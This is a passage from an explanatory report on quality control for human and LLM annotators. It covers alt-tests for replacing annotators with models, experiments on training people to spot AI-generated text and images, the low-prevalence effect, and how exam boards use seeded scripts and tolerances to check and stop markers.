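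$$S(f,x_i,j)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=h_k(x_i)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $m$ is the number of people who labeled the item, $h_k$ is annotator $k$, and $j$ is the annotator left out. Annotator $j$'s score uses her label in place of the model's. The researcher calculates $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as she does, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which she scores at least as well as the model.

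The model doesn't have to be better than she is. Because it is cheaper, the test allows it to fall short by a margin, $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model beats annotator $j$ if $\rho_j^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_j^h-\varepsilon$, according to the statistic

$$t_j=\frac{\bar d_j-\varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

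where $\bar d_j$ is $\rho_j^h-\rho_j^f$, $s_j$ is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and $n$ is the number of items. A strongly negative $t_j$ favors the model. After a correction for running several tests at once, the researcher counts the annotators the model has beaten. If it beats at least half of them, it may replace human annotators.

Here is an invented example with three annotators and 100 items.

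| Annotator left out | Model closer to the rest | Annotator closer | Tied | p, margin 0.2 | p, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 15 | 10 | 75 | < 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Eli | 10 | 14 | 76 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Farah | 8 | 22 | 70 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

The model beats Dana and Eli and passes with the margin for experts, but it beats only Dana and fails with the margin for crowd workers. So the same labels can justify replacing three experts but not three crowd workers. The expert margin is larger on the reasoning that experts cost more, so a project should accept a larger loss in quality to avoid hiring them. That makes sense for a budget, but a project that hires experts because mistakes are dangerous should choose a smaller margin.

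Calderon and colleagues tried six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting. Results could also differ within a dataset. All the models tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on questions about color but struggled with questions about shape.

### Testing a model without shared annotators

On a crowdsourcing platform, hundreds of people may label a few items each, so there is often no group of annotators to leave out one by one. *AltRA-Test* needs only three or more human labels per item and ignores who gave them. The computer draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel, $R_h$, and for the mixed panel, $R_m$, and repeats this several hundred times. The model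 passes if

$$R_m-R_h+0.1\,(1-R_h)>0$$

in at least 95 per cent of the samples. The last term is the loss the test tolerates. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel may fall to 0.56.

The tolerance grows as human agreement falls, so a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree. In a panel of two people and the model, two of the three pairs include the model. If the model answers at random, those two pairs agree only by chance, and alpha falls to about a third of its value. A human alpha of 0.20 would drop to about 0.07, well below the minimum of 0.12 needed to pass. But a human alpha of 0.10 would drop to about 0.03, which is above the minimum of 0.01. In simulations, random answers began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

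They also simulated models that were better or worse than the human annotators. The test passed 88 per cent of the better models with 100 items and 98 per cent with 200. It passed fewer than 5 per cent of the worse ones.

On the photographs with established labels, the test made one mistake, a false rejection, across 45 combinations of model and prompt. But those combinations came from only ten models, so they are not 45 independent trials. The photographs also show everyday things such as cats and trucks, on which people had an alpha of 0.88, so the result is weak evidence of how the test would perform on judgments of whether a reply is helpful.

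On 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with one standard prompt, and in 95 when counting each model's best prompt. Taking the best of up to five attempts makes false acceptances more likely, as letting a human candidate retake a test would, so a project should choose its prompt on separate items before the test. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though human annotators agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.90.

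A model can also pass by matching the majority's labels. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Both tests use human agreement as the standard, so they cannot detect mistakes that people and the model share, and they can reject a model that is right where people are wrong. GPT-4's ratings of summaries matched the experts' ratings far better than the qualified Mechanical Turk workers' ratings did, so a test based on those workers could have failed GPT-4 for not sharing their mistakes. A project can guard against both problems by giving the model the same seeded-error test as its human annotators and reporting the model's hit rate and false alarm rate. The test items should be new,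 because a model may have seen published items and their answers in its training data.

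## Experiments on whether training improves annotators

Most of the projects described so far trained and screened annotators at the same time, so when the work improved, nobody could tell whether the annotators had learned or the weak ones had left. An experiment can separate these effects by training some people, leaving others untrained and keeping everyone's results.

### Three short trainings with GPT-3

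In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether each of five short texts came from a person or from GPT-3, then a leading language model. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. Untrained people were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new people, with 130 for each combination of training and type of text.

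| Training | What people did first | Pay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1.25 | 50% |
| Instructions | Read which features help (repetition, factual mistakes) and which mislead (grammar, spelling, style) | $1.25 | 52% |
| Examples | Judged three practice texts and saw the answer and an explanation after each | $1.75 | 55% |
| Comparison | Picked the machine's text from each of three pairs with the same opening, then saw the answer and an explanation | $2.25 | 53% |

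Only the examples produced a significant improvement, and only with all three types of text combined. A gain of five percentage points means one more right answer in every 20 texts.

Identifying who wrote a text is a different task from finding an error in it, but both depend on noticing small clues in fluent writing. Identifying the writer is convenient for experiments on training because the correct answers are certain.

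### Feedback after every item

Four years later, a Czech experiment had better results with a simpler method. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 people pairs of short texts that continued the same original passage, one written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person judged 17 pairs, plus three as attention checks. After every pair, a randomly chosen group saw which text was the machine's, with no explanation. The others saw their results only at the end.

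People given immediate feedback were right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for people without it. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 per cent with each trial, while the other group didn't improve. Feedback also corrected false confidence. Without it, people did worst at the highest level of confidence, where they were right less than half the time.

The amount of practice probably explains part of the difference from Clark's results. Her trainees got feedback on three texts, and the Czech group with feedback did clearly better only in the second half of the experiment. The Czech experiment might have found no benefit from feedback if it had stopped after three pairs.

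The Czech task also made the clues easier to learn. People could compare two continuations of one passage, and Milička and colleagues had set GPT-4o to always output its most likely next word, which tends to make text repetitive. In their published example, a mushroom expert in the machine's text begins four sentences in a row with "I love". The participants differed too, since many of the Czechs were volunteers from a university's research pool. No one can say how much each of these differences contributed. Milička and colleagues also measured accuracy while the feedback continued, so the result doesn't show how long the skill lasts without it.

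### Worked examples beat practice

More practice isn't always better. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) gave Mechanical Turk workers questions that took several web searches to answer. All workers except an untrained control group did two training tasks, and then everyone was given up to five test questions. Workers also had to write down their steps.

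| Training | Accuracy on test questions | Average pay for training | Finished, of those who started |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | $0 | 38% |
| Answer two extra questions, no feedback | 54% | $2.43 | 19% |
| Answer two gold questions, then see an expert's solution | 51% | $2.44 | 19% |
| Read two expert solutions | 61% | $0.20 | 39% |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 55% | $1.00 | 29% |

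Of the four training methods, reading expert solutions gave the best results and was the cheapest, not counting the cost of writing the solutions. Practice on gold questions, the method CrowdFlower used, gave the worst results.

Doroudi and colleagues assigned the 1,872 workers to groups evenly, but most dropped out, especially from the longest trainings, so the table compares only those who stayed. If those were the more determined workers, the comparison favored gold practice, yet it still did poorly.

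The workers' mistakes suggest what went wrong. Workers often stopped halfway and submitted an intermediate answer, such as the title of a story when the question required a further step. Those who had practiced on gold questions did this least, presumably because they had noticed themselves making the mistake in training. On one question where this mistake was common, 84 per cent of their answers were right, compared with 67 per cent for the untrained group. But on a question that asked for the name of a freeway and had no tempting intermediate answer, only 26 per cent of their answers were right, compared with 43 per cent for the untrained group.

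Doroudi and colleagues think that workers checked the expert's solution only to see what they had got wrong. Workers who got the training questions right may also have concluded that they could relax. If so, it might help to ask annotators to explain how the expert's approach differed from their own, though the experiment didn't test this.

Expert solutions aren't always available, so in a second experiment the researchers tried to improve the training in which workers checked each other's solutions. In the first experiment, workers did better after checking longer solutions, and whether they were correct seemed to make little difference. When the researchers gave each worker a short solution and then a long one, accuracy on the test questions was 59 per cent, the same as after training with expert solutions. A subgroup of 34 people who had checked a medium and a long solution reached 69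 per cent, but the researchers picked this subgroup after the experiment, so the result needs a fresh test.

Length is a crude guide to quality, and random examples may not help. In *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill (2019) had workers write reviews comparing similar products. Showing workers one or two randomly chosen examples by other workers did not significantly improve their reviews, but showing them examples of high enough quality did.

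### Showing workers the correct boxes

Those trainings came before the work, whereas *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested feedback during it. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around every face in photographs with one to 14 faces. On some photographs, which the researchers call "visible gold", the workers saw the correct boxes beside their own as soon as they submitted their answer.

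They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. If the correct box is 100 pixels square and a worker draws one of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the score is 9,000/11,000, or 82 per cent. A missed face scores zero.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| All visible gold at the start | 75.5 |
| One visible gold photograph for every four ordinary ones | 75.5 |
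| Frequent at first, then rarer | 75.7 |
| Same, with a running score, bonuses and removal of weak workers | 79.3 |

The study reports a relative improvement of 7 per cent, or 5.6 points, between the first and last rows. Feedback and a warning about poor work account for about two of those points. The rest came with the final version, which blocked anyone who failed three visible gold photographs in a row and had a low average. Removing weak workers raises the average even if nobody learns anything, so the 7 per cent isn't a measure of training.

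The smaller gain is also uncertain. The statistical tests treated each piece of work as a separate observation, but only 24 workers produced the results without visible gold, so a few unusually good or bad workers could shift the average by two points. Everyone had already qualified for this kind of work, though, and beginners might have learned more.

The timing of feedback may matter more than the averages suggest. The quality of the work declined over the job when all the feedback came at the start, but stayed steady when it was spread throughout. The schedule that started with frequent feedback used 11 gold photographs per 100 tasks, compared with 20 for the regular one.

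### What people learn from training

Some of the improvement comes from learning what the client counts as an error. The workers who read Doroudi's expert solutions rated them 4.08 out of 5 for helping them understand the task, but only 3.25 for improving their general search ability. An annotator may notice that a summary rounds 4.8 million to 5 million but not know whether the project accepts rounding. They can learn this from one example with the answer, but not from more practice without answers.

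Training also changes what people pay attention to. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their answers. Among untrained people, 47 per cent of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25 per cent concerned content. After training with examples, 33 per cent concerned form and 50 per cent concerned content. The Czech participants tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one, but this tendency was much weaker in the group that received feedback.

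The third change is in how readily annotators mark an item as wrong. An annotator who has just seen several planted errors may become more suspicious of every item. She will then catch more errors but also mark more correct items as wrong, without being any better at telling the two apart.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates skill from readiness. If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

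$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures skill and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant the person is to say "error".

The table applies this to three results. The false alarm rates and $d'$ are approximate values calculated from published figures. A hit here means recognizing that a text or image is machine-generated.

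| Training | Hit rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, comparison, news | 37% → 48% | 33% → 44% | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Clark, examples, stories | 36% → 53% | 40% → 39% | −0.1 → 0.4 |
| Kamali, images | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | 1.1 → 1.5 |

In the first row, the hit rate rose by 11 points, which would look like a success on a test with only machine-written news. The false alarm rate rose just as much, so people had only become more likely to say "machine". In the second row, only the hit rate rose, which suggests real learning, although the gain for stories alone wasn't statistically significant. The Czech experiment avoided this problem because every pair contained exactly one machine-written text, so nobody could score higher by saying "machine" more often.

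The third row comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). They tested 32 US government analysts on 40 images, gave them a 30-minute lesson on the typical faults of AI images, and tested them on another 40. Half the analysts saw the two sets of images in the reverse order.

The paper reports a gain of nine points, mostly on real photographs, but this seems to be a mistake. The figure is the difference between the two groups' improvements, which depends on which set of images was harder. When trained and untrained analysts are compared on the same images, the paper's coefficients give a gain of about six points on one set and five on the other, mostly on AI-generated images. The paper's separate analysis of skill and readiness, which averages the two groups, agrees with this,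 finding that $d'$ rose by 0.36 with no significant change in the criterion. The lesson probably worked, but no group did both tests without the lesson, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

Other training has made people more suspicious of genuine images. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an experiment with 184 people, those given a short training scored 2.79 points higher than the untrained group. They were better at recognizing synthetic faces but worse at recognizing real ones. A similar side effect in annotators would make good AI output look worse than it is.

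Computer code is closer to what many annotators check. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers put bugs into AI-written code that students were using. The students were much more likely to fix these bugs immediately than the AI's natural ones. The planted bugs were in code that was otherwise nearly right, whereas natural bugs more often meant that the code did something different from what the student wanted. Students described the exercise as useful practice in reading and debugging code, but training only on planted errors may leave people unprepared for a well-made answer that doesn't answer the question asked.

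### When errors are rare

Training sets usually contain many errors, because an annotator learns little from a long run of sound items. Real work may contain very few errors, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues were the first to study it in visual search. They found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

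When targets are rare, people miss more of them mostly because they become less ready to report one. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate fell from 58 to 40 per cent when targets appeared in a tenth of the trials instead of half. But false alarms also fell, from 2 to 0.4 per cent, and by a rough calculation sensitivity ($d'$) barely changed, from about 2.3 to 2.4. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were far more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity didn't change significantly. Small studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be too high. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, so expertise doesn't remove it.

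These experiments used images, and applying them to written work is an inference. Here is an invented example of what might happen to an annotator who trains on summaries that are half faulty and then gets work that is 5 per cent faulty. Suppose that each summary makes her suspicious to some degree. Sound summaries average 0 on this scale and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so her $d'$ is 2. She marks a summary as faulty when her suspicion passes a threshold. If a share $p$ of the summaries is faulty, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes in total is

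$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At this level of suspicion, the summary is equally likely to be faulty or sound. In training, $p$ is 0.5 and the best threshold is 1, which gives her a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false alarm rate of 16 per cent. At work, $p$ is 0.05 and the best threshold rises to 2.47. The table shows the results for 1,000 summaries, 50 of them faulty, if she keeps her old threshold, moves about halfway to the new one or moves all the way.

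| Threshold | Errors found, of 50 | Sound summaries marked wrong, of 950 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 42 | 151 | 84% |
| 1.75 | 30 | 38 | 94% |
| 2.47 | 16 | 6 | 96% |

Her skill is the same in every row. If she moves halfway, she misses 20 errors instead of 8, and her accuracy rises by ten points. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would think she was improving. Her training score, 84 per cent of errors caught, would also predict her work poorly.

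She isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. With her old threshold, almost four in five of her marks would be false. Which threshold is better for the project depends on how the marks are used. If a second person reviews every marked summary, each false mark takes a few minutes to check, and missed errors are probably worse. If the marks go straight into a model's training data, 151 false marks could do more harm than 12 extra missed errors.

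### Remedies for missed errors

More feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward "nothing here" was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An annotator who sees gold answers in their natural proportions would also learn to expect nothing, much as the CrowdFlower workers learned to expect "Not Matching".

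Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite and widen their idea of what they are looking for. An annotator who has found no wrong facts for an hour might start marking clumsy sentences as errors. Withholding answers altogether therefore can't solve the problem.

Wolfe and colleagues had more success with short bursts of frequent targets. People got feedback during the bursts but not during the long stretches between them, and they remained more willing to report targets after a burst ended. Annotators could similarly stop after every 200 summaries to do 20 practice items, half of them faulty, with answers provided. This would work by making errors seem more common than they are, so it suits projects where misses are worse than false alarms.

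Researchers have also given people false feedback, telling them they had missed targets when there were none. This helped people find more real targets, but when another team exaggerated misses in a mammogram task, people became too ready to report cancer. False feedback would also be a bad idea for annotators because it teaches them that sound work is faulty. Rewards are more honest, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that they reduced the effect.

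*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If so, changing their expectations won't be enough, and shorter sessions or more varied work might help more than another lesson.

Hidden checks add errors to the work, but usually too few to make errors common. Adding 50 checks to the 1,000 summaries, half of them faulty, would raise the share of faulty items from 5 to about 7 per cent. Raising that share to half would take 900 planted errors and nearly double the work.

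Having two people read everything may be a better use of that effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets (catch trials) didn't improve sensitivity over double screening. Suppose two annotators with the middle threshold in the table read all 1,000 summaries, and the project counts a summary as faulty if either marks it. If their mistakes are independent, together they will find 42 of the 50 errors, as many as one annotator with the old threshold, and wrongly mark about 75 sound summaries instead of 151.

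## Seeded scripts and stopped markers in examinations

English exam boards also need many people to apply one standard, and they have rules for when a marker fails to. The boards mark GCSEs and A levels, which students usually take at 16 and 18, under a government regulator, Ofqual. One board, AQA, marks around 10 million scripts (a script is one student's answers to one exam paper) every summer, according to its *Quality assessment*. Most markers are current or former teachers, and Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) says they average 20 years of teaching and ten of examining. The boards still test them before they start and keep checking them afterwards.

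### Definitive marks and tolerances

After an exam, senior examiners meet to read a selection of students' answers. They amend the mark scheme, the rules for awarding marks, if the answers show that it needs changing. They also agree on the right mark for each answer, called the definitive mark. Some of these answers become practice material, some become a qualification test, and others become seeds, which the on-screen marking system mixes at random into each marker's queue.

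According to Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), about one answer in 20 was a seed at most boards. The rate was one in ten at the International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs its own diploma. A seed is an ordinary answer from that year's exam, so it has no artificial error that could reveal it as a seed, unlike CrowdFlower's altered listings or Graham's damaged translations.

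A marker passes a seed if her mark is within a set distance, called the tolerance, of the definitive mark. The International Baccalaureate explains this with the example of two teachers who agree that a piece of work is good but give it 29 and 30.

In this invented example, a question is worth 12 marks, the tolerance is one mark, and every twentieth answer is a seed. The board stops any marker who marks outside the tolerance on two seeds in a row.

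| Seed | Answers marked so far | Definitive mark | Marker's mark | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 0 | Within tolerance |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 5 | +1 | Within tolerance |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 8 | −1 | Within tolerance |
| 4 | 80 | 6 | 8 | +2 | Outside |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 7 | +2 | Outside, so she has to stop |

She last passed a seed at the 60th answer, so the 38 students' answers she has marked since then are the most doubtful.

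The best number of misses to allow depends on the consequences of a stop. Suppose a weak marker is outside tolerance on 30 per cent of answers and a good one on 5 per cent. If the board stopped markers at the first miss, it would stop the weak marker after 67 answers on average and the good one after 400. If it waited for two misses in a row, the averages would be about 290 and 8,400. A board can reasonably stop a good marker every 400 answers if the stop only means a phone call, but not if it means dismissal.

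### From a missed seed to re-marking

At AQA, the system alerts the marker and her team leader, a more senior examiner, when a mark is out of tolerance. If she isn't applying the mark scheme correctly, AQA stops her from marking until the team leader has discussed the differences with her. If it happens again, AQA can stop her permanently and have someone else re-mark her work.

Other boards add steps. WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, a flow chart from a Welsh board, shows that a marker who fails too many of the eight seeds for a question at the start must mark further answers after the discussion before she can begin. WJEC can also exclude markers from single questions, so it can keep someone who is too generous with essays but may be good at marking short calculations.

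The International Baccalaureate's *IB assessment principles and practices* (2016) describes a qualification test that allows a second attempt. A marker who is out of tolerance on any script gets feedback, then a second set of scripts once the team leader is satisfied. During live marking, anyone who misses a seed must read the definitive marks and the notes on them before continuing, and the IB suspends markers who keep missing seeds.

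In 2014, AQA, the IB and WJEC suspended markers automatically for failing too many seeds, while at the other boards a failure prompted the team leader to investigate. Every board required a human decision to remove a marker permanently. Ofqual's 2026 guidance still describes pausing or stopping markers while they retrain, and says that boards may check and correct their earlier marking.

Boards also rate markers at the end of the season. In summer 2012, five boards gave 2 per cent of their examiners the lowest of five ratings and 4 per cent the second lowest. Boards would not invite the lowest group to mark the same unit again, while the second-lowest group might return after retraining. But Ofqual found that boards more commonly dropped examiners who needed training if the subject had plenty of other examiners.

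### How often markers match the definitive mark

Seeds also show how consistent the marking is. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for Ofqual, lists the results of about 2.2 million physics seed marks from 2015. Of these, 94.7 per cent matched the definitive mark exactly and 99.4 per cent were within one mark (percentages calculated from the report's table). Most physics questions are worth six marks or fewer and have an objectively correct answer. Across subjects, exact agreement falls as the maximum mark for a question rises.

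In an update with the same title, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.2 million seed marks from summer 2017 to estimate how often a paper gets the grade that the definitive marks would have given it. These are the averages for some subjects, calculated from thresholds in the update.

| Subject | Chance that a paper gets its definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 86.1% |
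| Physics | 80.5% |
| French | 74.1% |
| Geography | 60.2% |
| English literature | 51.0% |
| History | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 44.6% |

Students usually take several papers in a subject, and the differences between markers partly cancel out. For whole qualifications, the chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 52 per cent in an English language and literature qualification to 96 per cent in a mathematics one. The chance of getting a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 95 per cent for every qualification.

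The boards record only one definitive mark for each seed, even when another mark would be just as defensible, so the 52 per cent doesn't mean that 48 per cent of those students got a wrong grade. The figures also depend on how far apart the grade boundaries are. A difference of two marks will often change the grade if the boundaries are three marks apart, but usually won't if they are 15 apart. So the table can't show that physics teachers are better markers than history teachers.

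### Why essays need wider tolerances

Two history markers who read an essay equally carefully may weigh a clear argument against thin evidence differently, whereas a physics marker checking whether a student converted centimeters to meters has no such judgment to make. Rhead and colleagues also found that the spread of differences from the definitive mark grew roughly in proportion to the maximum mark. A tolerance of one mark would therefore be lenient for a four-mark question and very strict for a 40-mark essay.

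Small differences on short questions add up too. In a simulation of two 60-mark physics papers, only 48 per cent of students on one paper and 21.5 per cent on the other received exactly the definitive total. With a tolerance of three marks, the shares rose to 100 and 94.4 per cent. The boards had agreed on a maximum tolerance of 6 per cent for samples of scripts marked on paper, and Ofqual noted that the tolerance could be zero in mathematics.

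A wide tolerance can hide a consistent bias. A marker who gives every script three marks too many will never fail a test with a three-mark tolerance, though she may push many students over a grade boundary. A board will notice the bias if it checks her average difference from the agreed marks as well as how often she falls outside the tolerance.

For marking on paper, boards could then adjust a marker's scores instead of correcting how she marked, which they call scaling. If she was two marks too generous throughout, they deducted two marks from all her scripts. This works only if her bias stays the same, so boards usually gave no feedback on the first sample of her marking, in case she changed. Scaling wouldn't help the marker in the invented example, because deducting two marks from all her scores would bring the last two seeds within tolerance but put the first and third outside it.

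AQA sometimes uses double marking instead of seeds for long essays. Two examiners mark the same answer, and if their marks are too far apart, a senior examiner decides the mark. This avoids setting a definitive mark in advance, but it can't detect a bias that both examiners share.

The usefulness of seeds also depends on which answers are chosen. Rhead and colleagues warn that a board could easily improve its figures by choosing answers that are simple to mark. If Ofqual set a minimum figure, boards would have a reason to do this, and the checks would become worse at finding weak markers. A company that sells labels and advertises its workers' accuracy on hidden checks has the same incentive.

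### Calibration tests at ETS

ETS, the American testing organization, makes raters of essays and other open answers requalify before every shift. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes the calibration test, in which raters score a set of responses that experts have already scored. Those who don't agree closely enough with the experts retrain and get one more chance. If they fail again, they can't score during that shift. A wrongly rejected rater therefore loses at most a day's work, so ETS can be stricter than if one bad result ended the job.

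ETS mixes seeds, which it calls "validity responses", into the responses raters score during a shift. At least two experts verify the score of each seed. If a rater gets one wrong, the scoring leader talks to her and rechecks more of her work. If the problem persists, ETS can remove the rater, cancel all her scores and have other raters rescore the responses, but the scoring leader must first consult the team responsible for the test.

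Validity responses are chosen to be clear examples of each score, so they can't show how raters handle borderline cases. ETS also has two raters score a random sample of ordinary responses, which includes some borderline ones, and compares their scores.

In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) adjust the amount of checking to suit the raters. In one case study, experienced raters who scored every day got a validity response about every 20 responses, and each leader supervised 12 raters. In the other, raters scored only occasionally, so they got one every ten responses and each leader supervised six.

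The first program also reviewed its answer key every quarter. It flagged any response on which fewer than 60 per cent of raters gave the expected score, and an expert then decided whether that score was right. The program didn't drop a response for low agreement alone. A response on the border between two scores could become a training example.

ETS has also tested whether raters' calibration performance predicts their later scoring accuracy. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, had 45 raters score 75 calibration essays and then another 100 essays with known scores. Raters who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second. Longer calibration tests predicted later accuracy better, but a ten-essay test classified 87 per cent of raters the same way as the full 75.

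The short test would still have wrongly passed or failed about six of the 45, judged by the long one. All the essays answered the same question under controlled conditions, so the link may be weaker in ordinary work.

Projects rarely learn this much about their own tests because people who fail never do the work. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest a study in which raters who fail still score under normal conditions, so that researchers can compare them with those who pass. An annotation project could do the same with a few failed candidates and keep their labels out of the final data.

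### How long the effect lasts

*Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) reports on 46 experienced raters who each scored up to 630 essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that daily calibration might be unnecessary. The result depended somewhat on the type of essay question and may not apply to beginners.

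Calibration gives everyone the same exercise, whereas a team leader's call deals with one person's mistakes. It is harder to tell whether those calls improve marking. The boards' descriptions of their procedures don't include how many stopped markers return or how well they mark afterwards, and even those figures could mislead. Suppose a good marker is outside tolerance on 10 per cent of answers and happens to miss two seeds in a row. She has a 90 per cent chance of passing the next one even if nobody calls her. A fair test would be to stop a group of similar markers, explain the mistakes to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two halves on new seeds.

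National figures don't resolve the question either. Exact agreement on six-mark questions in seven subjects was stable from 2013 to 2017, but feedback may have helped individual markers within a season without making marking overall more consistent from year to year, particularly as the questions changed.

### Exam answers and AI output

Hidden checks, a chain of senior reviewers and the exam boards' approach to authority would work much the same way for people who judge AI output. The International Baccalaureate tells markers that the principal examiner decides the right answer and that everyone else must follow it. AI companies do something similar when they select annotators who agree with their developers about which response is better.

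The main difference is that exam marking is much more repetitive. The senior examiners settle the mark scheme before the main marking starts, and a marker may then read hundreds of answers to one question, so a seed closely resembles the rest of her work. Someone who judges chatbot responses might see a recipe, a legal question and a computer program within an hour, and judging the recipe well is weak evidence that she can judge the program. A project can reduce this problem if it sorts the work by type and qualifies people separately for each, as WJEC does with questions.

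The task can also change while annotators are working. One meeting of senior examiners, which usually took two or three days for on-screen marking in 2014, is enough for an exam season. An AI project may need to repeat that work whenever the model or the rules change.

Exam marking tolerances don't always carry over to annotation either. They suit ratings on a scale, such as helpfulness from 1 to 7, where a 5 instead of a 6 may be a reasonable difference of opinion. But a tolerance can't be applied when an annotator either catches an error or misses it, such as a wrong date in a summary.

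## Retraining or replacing an annotator who fails

Annotation projects have to decide whether to retrain or replace an annotator who keeps failing checks. Five projects that published their rules handled failure differently, and only one measured whether its rules improved the work.

### Five projects' rules

For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026), 14 undergraduates in Bangladesh labeled about 200,000 social media comments on the country's 2024 uprising as positive, neutral or negative. For *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), students and crowd workers checked questions designed to test AI tutors. The annotators in *MULTIWORLDBENCH* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated videos of a Minecraft world from two players' viewpoints.

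For *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) paid 64 people to judge AI feedback on short stories. The researchers had damaged many of the stories by swapping or deleting sentences or by repeated machine translation. In the oldest project, *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017), Mechanical Turk workers clicked on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of an object in a photograph, and a program drew a box from the four clicks.

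| Project | Test and later checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alim and colleagues | Kappa of at least 0.65 to start, then 2% hidden checks | Pause, retrain and retest the annotator; review the affected batches |
| Hazra and colleagues | 8 of 10 on a test, which for the undergraduates had five sound and five faulty questions | Replace the annotator |
| Xu and colleagues | 30 practice items with mistakes reviewed, then inspection of 20% of each batch | If more than 10% of inspected items are wrong, give the whole batch to someone else |
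| Rashkin and colleagues | Quiz on three stories, then a review after every batch | Remove the annotator's work and have others redo it |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 20 correct clicks on five images, then one hidden check in every ten images | Show the mistakes and allow unlimited retakes; block any batch with a failed check |

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the effect. They ran the task on 200 images in three versions and scored each box by how closely it overlapped the correct one. The average overlap was 75.4 per cent without a test, 85.7 per cent with it, and 87.1 per cent with the hidden checks as well. Two sets of expert boxes for the same photo collection overlapped by 88 per cent, so there was little left to gain. But the improvement from the test reflects both what people learned from the feedback and the loss of people who gave up, and the researchers don't report how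 many gave up or how many attempts the others needed.

Rashkin and colleagues report replacing about 360 of some 5,760 responses, which is as many as four average annotators produced and took about eight hours to redo at the median speed. They don't report whether the new responses were better.

Hazra and colleagues report that all three doctoral students passed, as did 24 of 33 crowd workers and six of seven undergraduates. They replaced the seventh undergraduate, a physics student. The result may have been correct, but the test was too short to give much confidence in it. Even if all seven undergraduates had been right 90 per cent of the time, there would have been a 40 per cent chance of at least one failing. Ten more questions would have taken about 25 minutes and cost about $2 at the project's student rate.

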